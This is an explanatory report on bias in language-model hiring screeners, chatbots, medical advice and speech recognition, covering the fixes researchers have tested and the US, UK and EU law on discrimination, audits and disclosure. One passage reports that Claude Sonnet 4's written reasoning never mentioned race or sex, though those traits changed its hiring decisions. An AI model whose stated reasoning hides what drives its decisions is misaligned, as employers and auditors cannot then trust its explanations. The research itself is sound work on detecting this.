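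The researchers tested the first two steps on three models with 18 identities, covering education, religion, race, employment, age and gender. They measured how far accuracy for each identity was from the average across identities, and report that the method reduced this variation by 77% on average. Llama 3.3 answered 80.5% of the TruthfulQA questions correctly with the method and 80.3% when the questions mentioned no identity, so hiding identity did not reduce its accuracy on that test.

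However, most of the original differences were small. For Llama 3.3 on TruthfulQA, the average deviation fell from 0.89 percentage points to 0.15. The method requires extra model calls for every question. It works only on identities that users state, so it would not help someone whose dialect or second-language English leads to a worse answer.

### Why hiding identity can fail

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested anonymous résumés for jobs in Singapore. They wrote one résumé for each of 100 jobs, then made versions that differed only in languages, activities, volunteer work and hobbies. All 18 models could identify the intended ethnicity and gender almost perfectly. Gemini 3 Flash could identify ethnicity from the languages alone, but identified gender mainly from activities and hobbies.

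When the models compared each version with the same résumé without the additions, the gap in win rates between the most and least favored groups averaged 6.5 percentage points. Résumés suggesting a Chinese or white man generally did best, and those suggesting an Indian or Malay applicant did worst. The researchers used deliberately stereotyped details, so real résumés may produce smaller gaps. Deleting all such details would remove proxies, but it would also remove information that could matter for the job, such as membership of a robotics club, or the ability to speak Malay when an employer needs it.

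A language model can even add a proxy for a protected trait that was not in the source material. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had models write German résumés under 40 different names, using 30 real job-seeker profiles that contained no information about gender. They then removed the names and neutralized gendered job titles, which are common in German. A simple program that looked only at which words appeared could still reliably tell the résumés written for men from those written for women. Differences between résumés written under German and Turkish names were much harder to detect. An applicant who uses a chatbot to write her résumé could therefore reveal her gender through wording she did not choose.

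In medicine, hiding a patient's identity can remove information that a model needs, such as the patient's sex when pregnancy could explain the symptoms. Ancestry can also matter, since sickle cell disease is more common among people of West African descent. Omar and colleagues warn that removing such details could have unintended effects where sex differences are medically relevant.

Zhang and colleagues' relevance check is meant to prevent this kind of mistake. People agreed with its rewriting in 98.8% of 500 cases, but those were general-knowledge questions. The check also sometimes removed a word that mattered, as when it changed a question about what it means when a woman has short hair into one about a person. A similar mistake could be dangerous in a question about bleeding or a drug dose.

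### Instructions not to discriminate

The easiest fix is to tell the model to ignore race, sex and other protected traits. This had worked well in simple experiments, so Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested it with more realistic hiring prompts in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They used four instructions, ranging from a short reminder about discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles.

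The four open-weight models the researchers tested showed gaps of less than about 2 percentage points in interview rates when the prompts were simple. The researchers then added an employer's name and location and a description of its culture from its careers page. When these details described Meta, Mistral's gap rose from 2 to 11 points, even though the prompt still included instructions against bias. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they had to answer only yes or no.

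All the significant gaps favored Black applicants over white ones and women over men, as did most of those in Gao and colleagues' tests of newer models. The gaps remained when the researchers deleted Meta's statements about diversity, so those statements were not the cause. Asking for step-by-step reasoning removed the racial gap, but it came back when the prompt said to accept only the top 10% of candidates. An employer that tested its instruction on one prompt could therefore introduce a bias later by editing the job's requirements.

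Instructions were unreliable for chatbots as well. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, telling the model not to use the user's identity reduced the variation by 73% on one test and by about 10% on two others, but increased it by 32% on a test of whether models refuse dangerous requests. When Tan and colleagues asked models for a short explanation before each hiring decision, the average gap between groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 points in direct comparisons. Some models improved and others got worse, with no significant overall trend.

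Seven of the 24 medical studies in Omar and colleagues' review tried to reduce bias, four by changing the prompt and three with algorithms that alter the model. Six of the seven reported smaller disparities, but this is weak evidence that patients would now get better advice. The review found little data on how large the improvements were, and the studies measured them in different ways. The three algorithms were tested on BERT-type models, which are much older and smaller than today's chatbots. Only one of the seven studies examined medical advice to patients, and the review lists its result as a possible age bias, not an improvement.

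### Changes inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove race and sex from the model's internal activity. They ran a separate set of made-up cases through each model and calculated the average activity for two groups, such as Black and white people. The difference between the averages gives a direction in the model's internal space. The researchers then moved the activity for every résumé to the midpoint between the groups along that direction. If *v* is the activity, *u* the direction (with length 1) and *b* the midpoint, the new activity is

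*v*′ = *v* − (⟨*v*, *u*⟩ − *b*)*u*

Here ⟨*v*, *u*⟩ is the position of *v* along the direction. For example, if one group averages 3 and the other 1, every résumé moves to 2 along that direction and otherwise stays the same.

This kept the gap below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1. It also worked when the only sign of race was a college, such as the historically Black Morehouse or the mostly white Emory, although the researchers had calculated the direction without colleges. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by 0.1 points for Mistral but by 3.7 for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models.

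The edit requires access to the model's internals, so an employer that rents GPT-4o from OpenAI can't make it. Karvonen and Marks tested only Black and white applicants and only men and women. They also didn't measure whether the edited models chose better applicants.

Peña and colleagues instead removed gender information during training. They attached a second program to predict a candidate's gender from the scorer's internal activity, and trained the scorer to make those predictions fail. Women's share of the list rose to 45.8%, less than with hidden words, but the scorer found 83% of qualified candidates. This was more than the version trained on unbiased scores found, and removing gender alone doesn't obviously explain the difference.

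A similar technique can add information about a dialect to help a model respond to it better. In *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, researchers calculated how models' internal activity shifts from standard to African American English, then pushed the activity in that direction. The models then matched the dialect 18 to 24 points more often, about twice the improvement from further training. The share of tweets that Llama 3.1 70B gave different sentiment labels in the two varieties fell from 49% to 35%. Most models lost little fluency in standard English, but Phi-3's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by 19%. The method could also displease users who want a chatbot to understand their dialect but not write in it.

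### Checks on the output

A final safeguard is to check a model's answers before anyone acts on them, but reading its explanations is a poor way to detect bias. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés for which Claude Sonnet 4 changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or sex changed. Race and sex never appeared in its written reasoning.

Comparing decisions is more informative. An employer could run each résumé again under a different name and have a person review it if the result changed. This would double the cost, flag random changes, which were common even in tests of GPT-6 models, and miss proxies for group membership that stay in both versions. Reviewers may also fail to correct the flagged decisions, since participants in Wilson and colleagues' hiring experiment mostly followed biased recommendations.

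For chatbots, the check in Zhang and colleagues' third step compares a personalized answer with the neutral one. They tested it by adapting answers for high school students and people with PhDs. Without the check, asking for a different style increased the difference in accuracy between the two groups on two of three tests. With the check, the models could still change the reading level, and accuracy stayed similar for both groups.

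### A vendor's claim about its own model

An employer can buy a model built for hiring instead of repairing a general one. In *Evaluating the promise and pitfalls of LLMs in hiring decisions*, Anzenberg, Chandrasekar and colleagues compared Match Score, a model sold by Eightfold AI, with nine general models on about 10,000 real pairs of candidates and jobs. All four researchers work for Eightfold, and one is a co-founder, so they have a stake in the result.

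Match Score's lowest reported impact ratio between racial groups was 0.957, compared with 0.809 for DeepSeek R1, the best general model on this measure. Match Score also ranked a random successful candidate above a random unsuccessful one 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best general models. Names and contact details were hidden from every model, so names can't explain the gaps.

The comparison favors Match Score in several ways. Eightfold trained it on hiring data, while the general models got only a prompt. The researchers counted candidates as successful if an employer interviewed them on site, made them an offer or hired them. If recruiters had seen Match Score's ratings before deciding, the ratings may have influenced the outcomes they were supposed to predict. The cutoff also passed about two-thirds of candidates, which makes impact ratios look better than they would if only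 a few passed.

Even on Eightfold's figures, the result depends on the groups compared. GPT-4o passed men and women at almost equal rates (a ratio of 0.997), while Match Score passed men less often than women (0.933). GPT-4o's lowest racial ratio was 0.774 for Native American applicants, with a margin of error of 0.071, and its ratio for Black applicants was 0.86. The study is a reason to test specialized models, but an employer would need an independent comparison on its own applicants before relying on these results.

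### Smaller gaps and better service

A fix can close a gap without helping the worst-off group. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine speech recognizers on recordings of Americans reading the same set of sentences. Every recognizer had its highest word error rate on Black speakers. The table compares two of the recognizers.

| Recognizer | Black speakers | White speakers | Ratio |
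|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large-v3 | 10.25% | 9.42% | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.45% | 2.79% | 3.03 |

Whisper's error rates are more equal across the two groups, but Qwen transcribes Black speakers more accurately. When the researchers silenced 30% of each recording, the relative gaps between ethnic groups narrowed for all nine recognizers, even though the transcripts got worse for everyone. They recommend reporting each group's error rate as well as the ratio.

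Improving a model's average accuracy can also fail to help the group it serves worst. On another set of recordings, Whisper's overall error rate fell from 12.6% in the medium version to 11.0% in the large one, but the rate for speakers with Indian accents rose from 13.2% to 19.0%, largely because the large version added words that nobody had said.

The same conflict appears in Peña and colleagues' hiring results. Hiding gendered words made the list almost equal, with 246 women among the 500 candidates. Removing gender inside the model produced a list with only 229 women, but it included 79.6% of the qualified women instead of 76.4%. This method helped qualified men even more, so the gap between the sexes was wider.

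## Anti-discrimination law applied to language systems

Discrimination laws hold employers, hospitals and other organizations responsible for harm that has already occurred. Most of these laws predate language models, but they apply whether a recruiter or a program rejects an applicant. An employer whose résumé screener still passes one group less often after every attempt to fix it may have to defend the gap in court.

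### A disparate impact claim over a résumé screener

Suppose a screener deducts points for gaps in employment. Over a year it passes 300 of 1,000 women and 450 of 1,000 men who apply for similar jobs. A woman it rejected who wants to sue under Title VII must first file a charge with the EEOC, within 180 or 300 days depending on the state. She can go to court once the agency gives her a "right to sue" letter.

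A plaintiff must first identify a particular employment practice that causes the disparity. Blaming an employer's hiring in general is usually not enough. In *Wards Cove v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that relied only on the racial makeup of the workforce at a salmon cannery. But Title VII lets a court treat a whole decision process as one practice if its elements can't be separated for analysis. This could help an applicant rejected by a language model, because the model's score may have no separate parts to test.

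She then has to show the disparity, and the best evidence is the employer's own records. The selection rates are 30% for women and 45% for men, an impact ratio of 0.67. That gap is about seven standard deviations from the result expected if the screener passed women and men at the same underlying rate, and the Supreme Court has treated more than two or three as suspicious. The employer can't excuse the gap by showing that recruiters later hired enough women to make up for it, because the Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory earlier step.

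The records don't prove that the deduction caused the gap, so an expert could score the same 2,000 résumés again with the deduction switched off. If 42% of the women and 46% of the men then passed, the deduction would account for 11 of the gap's 15 percentage points. A paired test that swaps names would not detect this effect.

The employer can still win by proving that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The strongest evidence would be that applicants with higher scores later did the job better. The model's high score on a general benchmark wouldn't show this, and neither would its agreement with past hiring decisions, which may be biased.

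If the employer succeeds, the applicant can try to show that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would work equally well and do less harm. Here the obvious alternative is the screener without the deduction. Alternatives are easier to test when software does the screening than when recruiters do, because an expert can run the same résumés through another model or prompt. But the expert also has to show that the alternative selects equally good workers.

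A successful plaintiff can get back pay and a court order to change the practice. Title VII allows compensatory and punitive damages only for intentional discrimination, so plaintiffs have a reason to allege intent as well. A paired test is more useful for a claim of intentional discrimination, but courts have not settled whether an employer is responsible for a model's output changing with a name, particularly if the employer did not know about it.

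An employer can defeat a disparate-impact age claim by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. Two federal appeals courts have held that job applicants can't bring such claims, though the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* disagreed. An applicant suing under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) doesn't need group statistics, since the act bans selection criteria that screen out an individual because of a disability, unless the criteria are job related and necessary. The act also requires reasonable accommodations such as captions.

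### Legal limits on closing the gap

Since 1991, Title VII has banned employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. This probably rules out the simplest way to equalize men's and women's selection rates, which is to raise women's scores.

*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) also limits what an employer can do after seeing the results. The city of New Haven discarded a promotion exam on which white firefighters had done better than others, because it feared a disparate impact lawsuit. The Supreme Court held that discarding the results was illegal, since the city had no strong basis in evidence that it would lose such a lawsuit. The Court also said that an employer may consider how to give everyone a fair opportunity while it is designing a test. Comparing several screeners before using one is therefore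 safer than overriding a screener after seeing who passed.

### When a vendor is liable

An employer remains responsible for its hiring decisions when it buys the software that makes them. Its contract with the vendor may let it recover its losses, but the contract doesn't remove the applicant's claim against the employer.

Title VII also covers an employer's agents. In 2024 the judge in *Mobley v. Workday* accepted that a vendor could be an agent if, as alleged, employers had delegated to it the task of rejecting applicants. On this reasoning, a company that ranks and rejects applicants is more exposed to liability than one that sells a spreadsheet employers use to sort them. A developer that rents a general language model to a screening company is even further removed from the hiring decision, since no employer has asked it to judge applicants.

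California law is clearer about when an employer's agent is liable. The state's supreme court held in 2023 that a business with at least five employees can be directly liable when it acts as an employer's agent in activities the state's employment discrimination law regulates. State rules on automated decisions now list applicant screening among the functions that can make a company an agent.

### Federal enforcement since January 2025

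In January 2025 the EEOC removed its guidance on AI in employment from its website, including the 2023 document on adverse impact. It also took down a 2022 document on AI and the ADA and cut the jobs of many in-house statisticians and labor economists, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a law firm's annual review. The guidance had explained existing law, so removing it did not change employers' legal duties. Losing the statisticians may matter more, because disparate impact cases depend on their work.

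On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs all agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules on disparate impact. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says the order also requires a review of pending investigations, lawsuits and court settlements based on disparate impact. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close nearly all charges that relied solely on disparate impact by the end of the month, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). Workers would get right-to-sue letters and have 90 days to file a lawsuit, but Venable's *Another Blow to Disparate Impact* (2025) explains that they would not have an EEOC investigation to collect evidence for them. An applicant who doesn't know how an employer's software works would find that evidence hard to collect alone.

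The Justice Department went further on June 9, 2026, when its Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the executive branch, issued *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). The office concluded that the EEOC's approach is unconstitutional and proposed a narrower reading of the statute. That reading would presume that selection procedures such as aptitude tests are job related, and allow liability only for practices with no plausible connection to the job. The employer in the example would then probably win by arguing that recent work experience is useful. The opinion does not address age discrimination.

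The opinion doesn't amend Title VII, overrule the Supreme Court or bind federal courts, as Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) points out. Private plaintiffs and state agencies can still bring cases. But the Supreme Court has agreed to hear a disparate impact case that could affect employment law, according to Law360's *Employment Authority*.

The EEOC does not appear to have finished withdrawing the Uniform Guidelines, the source of the four-fifths rule. The agency's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would take effect in January 2027, according to the law firm Ogletree, but none seems to have appeared by early December. The federal personnel office has already removed the guidelines from its own rules, effective July 31, though federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures, according to the law firm NT Lakis. Withdrawal would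 remove a familiar method of measuring and justifying a disparity, but the underlying statute would remain in force.

In July 2026, the EEOC also voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and ethnicity. The agency has required these reports since 1966 (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). They cover employees, not applicants, so they cannot show a screener's selection rates, but they can help investigators spot a workforce whose makeup needs explaining.

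### The dispute over disparate impact

Supporters argue that disparate impact law covers harm that nobody intended. In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the case that established the theory, a power company required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more Black workers than white ones, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held the requirements illegal. Burrows emphasizes that the rule protects qualified workers of all backgrounds.

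Critics argue that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to discriminate. The Office of Legal Counsel argues that almost every job requirement disadvantages some protected group, so an employer worried about lawsuits will try to balance its results by race or sex. Its main example is *Ricci*, in which the city looked at the racial pattern in the scores and, because of it, denied promotions to people who had earned them. The office also considers the Uniform Guidelines, which list 34 essential items to document in one common kind of validation study, too burdensome. The office would still use disparate impact to detect likely intentional discrimination and allow statistics as evidence of intent.

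A group of former EEOC leaders, including Burrows, published a rebuttal in July 2026. They argue that Title VII has always covered more than intentional discrimination, because its original text also bans practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of opportunities. They say the Justice Department offers no evidence that the established reading pressures employers into race-based decisions. Husch Blackwell reports that they also object that the department's reading would let employers use AI tools without checking them against the job's requirements.

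Part of the dispute is about how employers respond to legal risk. *Ricci* shows that fear of a lawsuit can lead to an illegal decision, but one case can't show how often this happens. If employers faced legal risk based on selection rates alone, they would be under strong pressure to balance groups, particularly since an employer that uses tests for many jobs will find some gaps by chance. The right to justify a gap reduces that pressure, but only if employers can afford to prove that a good test is job related.

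The narrower reading, which targets likely intent, would miss many of the differences researchers have found in screening tools, even when the tool is bad at identifying capable workers. This is because a language model has no motive, and an employer that never measures its results may not know about a gap between groups.

### Decision tools and machine translation in health care

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination based on race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. A 2024 rule applies this ban to "patient care decision support tools". The term covers flowcharts as well as software, according to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*. The tools may be used to assess a patient's health, determine whether a treatment is necessary or recommend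 care.

Hospitals and other covered organizations must make reasonable efforts to find out which of their tools use race, sex or another protected trait as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. These duties might cover a model that reads a patient's race in a medical file, but not one that gives worse advice because of spelling errors, since spelling doesn't directly measure a protected trait. The general ban on discrimination would still apply to the second model.

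The same rule requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when accuracy is essential, when the text is critical to a patient's rights or access to care, or when the original contains complex or technical language. A hospital that uses a chatbot to translate instructions for a blood thinner would need this review. The requirement applies to written text, so it doesn't cover every conversation through a translation app.

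Both provisions survived *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, in which a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that dealt with gender identity. The official list of those parts in the Federal Register (2026) includes neither the section on decision tools (92.210) nor the one on language access (92.201). The health department, HHS (2026), announced on June 1 that the rule's core protections remained in effect.

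But the rule doesn't cover a company that offers a health chatbot directly to the public and receives no federal health funding. Patients may also struggle to sue over an unintended racial disparity. Section 1557's ban on race discrimination comes from Title VI, the 1964 law on federally funded programs, and the Supreme Court held in 2001 that individuals can't sue under Title VI for disparate impact. Courts disagree about whether Section 1557 changes this.

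In December 2025 the Justice Department limited its Title VI rules to intentional discrimination, although data on unequal outcomes can still help prove intent, as the National Law Review explains. The change affects state courts that receive department funding, so it weakens one federal way to challenge a court's use of an unreliable translation app.

### Rules in four states

California, Illinois and New Jersey allow claims over unintended discrimination by AI. The main AI law in Texas does not.

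| State | Main rule and starting date | What it covers | Proof of intent required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Civil Rights Council rules, October 2025 | Employment | No |
| Illinois | Human Rights Act amendment, January 2026 | Employment | No |
| New Jersey | Disparate impact rules, December 2025 | Employment, housing, lending and businesses open to the public | No |
| Texas | Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, January 2026 | AI systems generally | Yes |

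Under California's rules, whether an employer tested for bias is relevant evidence in a discrimination case. Illinois bans employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, and from using zip codes as a proxy for a protected group. New Jersey's rules cover the most situations, since they could apply to a shop or clinic whose software serves one group badly, as well as to an employer.

The Texas act bans developing or deploying an AI system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and states that a disparate impact alone isn't enough to prove that intent. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act. However, a separate Texas employment law allows disparate impact claims against employers, so a rejected applicant may have a case under that law.

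Executive Order 14281 directs the US attorney general to consider whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact, according to the National Association of Realtors. Title VII generally leaves state discrimination laws in place, unless they require or permit something that Title VII forbids.

### Indirect discrimination in the UK and the EU

The UK's Equality Act bans indirect discrimination, which occurs when a "provision, criterion or practice" that applies to everyone puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. An organization can defend the practice by showing that it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. Judges consider less harmful alternatives as part of this defense, so the organization has to justify its choice, whereas under Title VII the applicant has to prove that a better alternative exists.

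British law also makes it easier to challenge software that nobody can explain. In *Essop v. Home Office* (2017), candidates from ethnic minorities passed a promotion test at about 40% of the white candidates' rate, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't have to explain the gap, but did have to show that the test put their group at a disadvantage and that they had each suffered that disadvantage. An employer could still show that a claimant failed for an unrelated reason, such as not preparing. A rejected applicant could use the same argument against a résumé screener if she obtained its pass rates.

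EU law defines indirect discrimination in nearly the same way, but its directives protect different groups in different settings. The ban on racial discrimination covers jobs, education, health care, and goods and services, while the directive on age, disability, religion and sexual orientation covers only employment. An older patient whom a speech recognizer misunderstands therefore has no claim under these directives, although national law may provide one.

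Applicants in the EU also have trouble getting evidence. In *Meister* (2012), a German company had twice rejected a Russian-born software developer without an interview. The EU's Court of Justice held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, but that a complete refusal to provide information could count toward an inference of discrimination.

### Why dialect can fall outside the law

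A Black American who gets worse answers from a shopping chatbot because she writes in African American English may have no federal claim. Title VII covers only employment. Another civil rights law bans racial discrimination in contracts but requires proof of intent. The federal law on public accommodations lists places such as hotels, restaurants and theaters, and doesn't clearly cover a chatbot.

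Even in hiring, a plaintiff has to connect the dialect to a protected trait. She could argue that a screener that marks down the dialect has a disparate impact on Black applicants, but she would need the screener's results for those applicants, many of whom write their résumés in standard English. An experiment that converts text into dialect wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't measure the screener's effect on actual applicants.

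An employer might also argue that people can change how they write. In 2016, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by a Black woman who lost a job offer because she wouldn't cut off her dreadlocks. The court held that Title VII protects traits a person can't change, not cultural practices. Courts have been more receptive to claims about foreign accents, which they link to national origin, but an employer can still reject someone whose accent materially interferes with the job.

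Language access rules protect people with limited English, so they don't cover fluent speakers of English dialects. A hospital may have to get a human translator to check a Spanish leaflet, but it has no similar duty when its chatbot makes errors interpreting an English dialect. A white speaker of Appalachian English has an even weaker claim than a Black speaker of African American English, because his dialect doesn't identify a group that federal law protects.

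The Equality Act covers services as well as employment, so a British user could bring a claim over a chatbot, but she would have to belong to a protected group. British courts have accepted that Scottish and English people can have different national origins, which might help a Scottish speaker whose speech a voice assistant fails to recognize. Someone with a Liverpool accent could not make that argument against a system that works well for other English people.

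Discrimination law can protect dialect speakers when a statute addresses language directly. In 1979, a federal judge in Michigan ruled for Black children whose teachers had not taken their home dialect into account when teaching them to read. The judge relied on a 1974 education law that requires schools to act on "language barriers".

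## Rules that require testing, audits and disclosure

A rejected applicant can't easily sue over a performance gap between groups that nobody has measured. Some newer laws therefore require companies to test their systems or publish results, whether or not anyone has proved discrimination.

Researchers have already found two failures of the kind these rules would need to detect. Pymetrics' pooled selection rates hid adverse impact on Black applicants at individual positions, and Amazon's shopping assistant gave more wrong answers to questions asked in some English dialects.

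### High-risk uses under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies most of its testing requirements only to two groups of "high-risk" systems. The first is systems intended for the uses listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, which include hiring, emergency care, asylum decisions and the courts. The second is AI in products that need an outside safety assessment under the EU laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices do.

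The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out how it interprets these categories. The table gives some of its examples for Annex III, but these examples don't bind the courts.

| Area | High-risk | Not covered or exempt |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Ranking CVs; scoring applicants' written or spoken answers | Helping applicants tailor their own CVs; scheduling interviews |
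| Health and care | Prioritizing emergency patients; rating the urgency of emergency calls; allocating home-care hours | Transcribing emergency calls; summarizing medical reports for an official who decides on benefits |
| Justice | Drafting judgments; choosing precedents that fit the facts of a case | Transcribing hearings; answering visitors' questions on a court's website |

Errors could do serious harm in some of the exempt uses. The European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* acknowledges that a faulty court transcript may affect someone's fundamental rights. It still leaves transcription off the list, because the software doesn't analyze the facts or the law. That could change if the software also picked out the key arguments for a judge.

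Other exemptions rely on a person to check the output. The European Commission exempts software that summarizes medical reports for a benefits decision if the official has to review their relevant information. It also exempts the translation of benefit applications because it considers translation a necessary step that doesn't decide who is eligible. But an official who can't read the original can't check the translation. If the Commission applied the same reasoning to asylum, translation software that changed "we" to "I" in a statement could also be exempt.

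The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include shopping assistants, so its high-risk duties would not have exposed the dialect errors in Amazon's assistant. Those duties would apply to an emergency triage chatbot with the same weakness. It is less clear whether they apply to a general chatbot that someone happens to ask about chest pain, because the classification depends on what the company intends the system to do.

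### When the duties start

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the start of the duties for Annex III uses, such as résumé screening, from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. It also postponed the duties for AI in Annex I products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2, 2028. The regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities that were not ready to assess systems.

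If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only if the system's design later changes significantly. An employer could therefore keep using a hiring screener from 2026 indefinitely, as long as the vendor didn't significantly change its design. Vendors often replace the language model inside a product, and authorities will have to decide when that counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

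### Data and testing duties

The provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, must do most of the testing. The European Commission's *Article 10* requires providers to examine the data they use to train and test a high-risk system for biases that could endanger health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. They must also take appropriate steps to detect, prevent and reduce these biases. The data must be sufficiently representative of the people the system will be used on, and must reflect where and in what setting it will be used.

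These duties cover bias that endangers health even if the people affected don't share a protected trait, so they could help dialect speakers whom discrimination law leaves out. A provider selling triage software to hospitals in Bavaria would have good reason to test it on local speech. But the Act doesn't list the groups to test, so a provider could overlook dialect.

The EU AI Act's duties are less likely to reveal a gap that pooled figures hide. Article 10 doesn't prescribe an impact ratio or require separate results for each job. A system's instructions must describe its accuracy, but the European Commission's text of Article 13 requires performance figures for specific groups only "when appropriate", so a vendor could argue that one figure for all its clients' applicants was enough.

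Before they use a high-risk system, some organizations must also assess how it could affect people's rights. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and users of certain credit and insurance systems. The assessment describes who will be affected, the risks to them and how people will supervise the system. A public hospital would have to do one for triage software, but an ordinary private employer would not need one for a résumé screener.

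The 2026 amendment also clarifies the powers of public bodies that enforce discrimination law. They can ask the authorities that supervise AI for documents kept under the Act, and those authorities must get the documents from the provider or user if necessary. This could help an investigator who suspects a gap at one employer, but it would help less if the vendor had calculated only a pooled figure, because the power covers existing documents and doesn't clearly let the investigator order a new analysis.

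Outside researchers will have less information about AI systems used in asylum cases. Providers and public authorities must register high-risk systems in an EU database, but systems for asylum, migration and border control go into a section that the public can't see, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law.

### Sensitive data for detecting bias

To compare groups, a company needs to know who belongs to each. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age aren't among them, so a company can compare men with women more easily than ethnic groups.

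The AI Act's exception for bias testing originally covered only providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to organizations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems. Under it, an employer can test a screener it has bought, and a company can test a shopping chatbot. The exception already applies, so providers can prepare for the 2027 deadline.

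According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 4a*, the use of sensitive data must be strictly necessary and meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be good enough.
2. Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect it, for example by replacing names with codes.
3. Only authorized people have access, and the organization documents that access.
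4. Nobody else receives or sees the data.
5. The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or reached the end of the retention period, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed the data.

The first condition rules out the exception for some tests, because an auditor can swap names on a résumé or rewrite a question in a dialect without collecting anyone's ethnicity. But an employer needs data on real applicants' ethnicity to find out whether a screener that marks down certain postcodes rejects more applicants from one ethnic group.

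The fourth condition may make outside checks harder. A European vendor relying on Article 4a might conclude that it couldn't do what pymetrics did and share applicants' ethnicity with academics. The fifth condition protects applicants, but a company that deletes the data after fixing one bias may have to collect it again to test the next version.

In January 2026, the two EU data protection bodies recommended that the wider exception still be used only when strictly necessary and with robust safeguards, according to the National Law Review. The final text keeps the same conditions for everyone who uses the exception. Under that text, extending the exception to other companies does not oblige them to look for bias, so a company with a chatbot that isn't high-risk may use the exception to test it but doesn't have to.

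### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law allows employers and employment agencies to use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have helped develop or use the tool, and can't have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor.

If a tool accepts or rejects people, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. If the tool scores people instead, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median, then divides each share by the highest one.

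The employer must publish the ratios on its website, along with the source of the data and the number of people whose sex or race was unknown. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, although potential plaintiffs could use that ratio as evidence.

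The calculation for scores can miss a gap in who gets interviews. Suppose 1,000 people apply, half from group A and half from group B, and 250 from each group score above the median. The published ratio would be 1. If the employer interviews only the 50 highest scorers, and 40 of them are from group A, then 8% of group A and 2% of group B get an interview, a ratio of 0.25.

The audit can also hide a gap at one employer by pooling its data with other employers' data. A vendor may give the auditor data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's example appears to merge all of it. An employer that has already used the tool can rely on such an audit only if it contributed its own data, but that data may be a small part of the total.

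Breaking the figures down by occupation would help only a little. In the pymetrics data for computing and mathematical jobs, the pooled impact ratio for Black applicants was 0.81, just above the four-fifths threshold. Bommasani and colleagues tested the 48 positions separately and found adverse impact on Black applicants in eight. They recommend that auditors calculate results for each position.

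Local Law 144 would help dialect speakers even less. It doesn't cover customer service or medical advice, and its hiring audits don't group people by language, age or disability. If a screener marked down African American English, the ratio for Black applicants might fall slightly, but the published figures would not show that dialect was the cause.

### Evidence on compliance

In *Null Compliance*, a study published in 2024, 155 student investigators looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Employers without these documents did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgment. Under the city's rules, a tool meets that standard if the employer relies only on its score, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions.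 An employer can decide that its recruiters give the score less weight than that and publish neither an audit report nor a notice.

An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer has no tool, has an exempt one or is breaking the law. Bommasani and colleagues cite this problem as evidence that the law has had limited effect. Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have produced results that even across groups, but employers with worse results also had more reason to stop using a tool or to decide that the law didn't apply to it.

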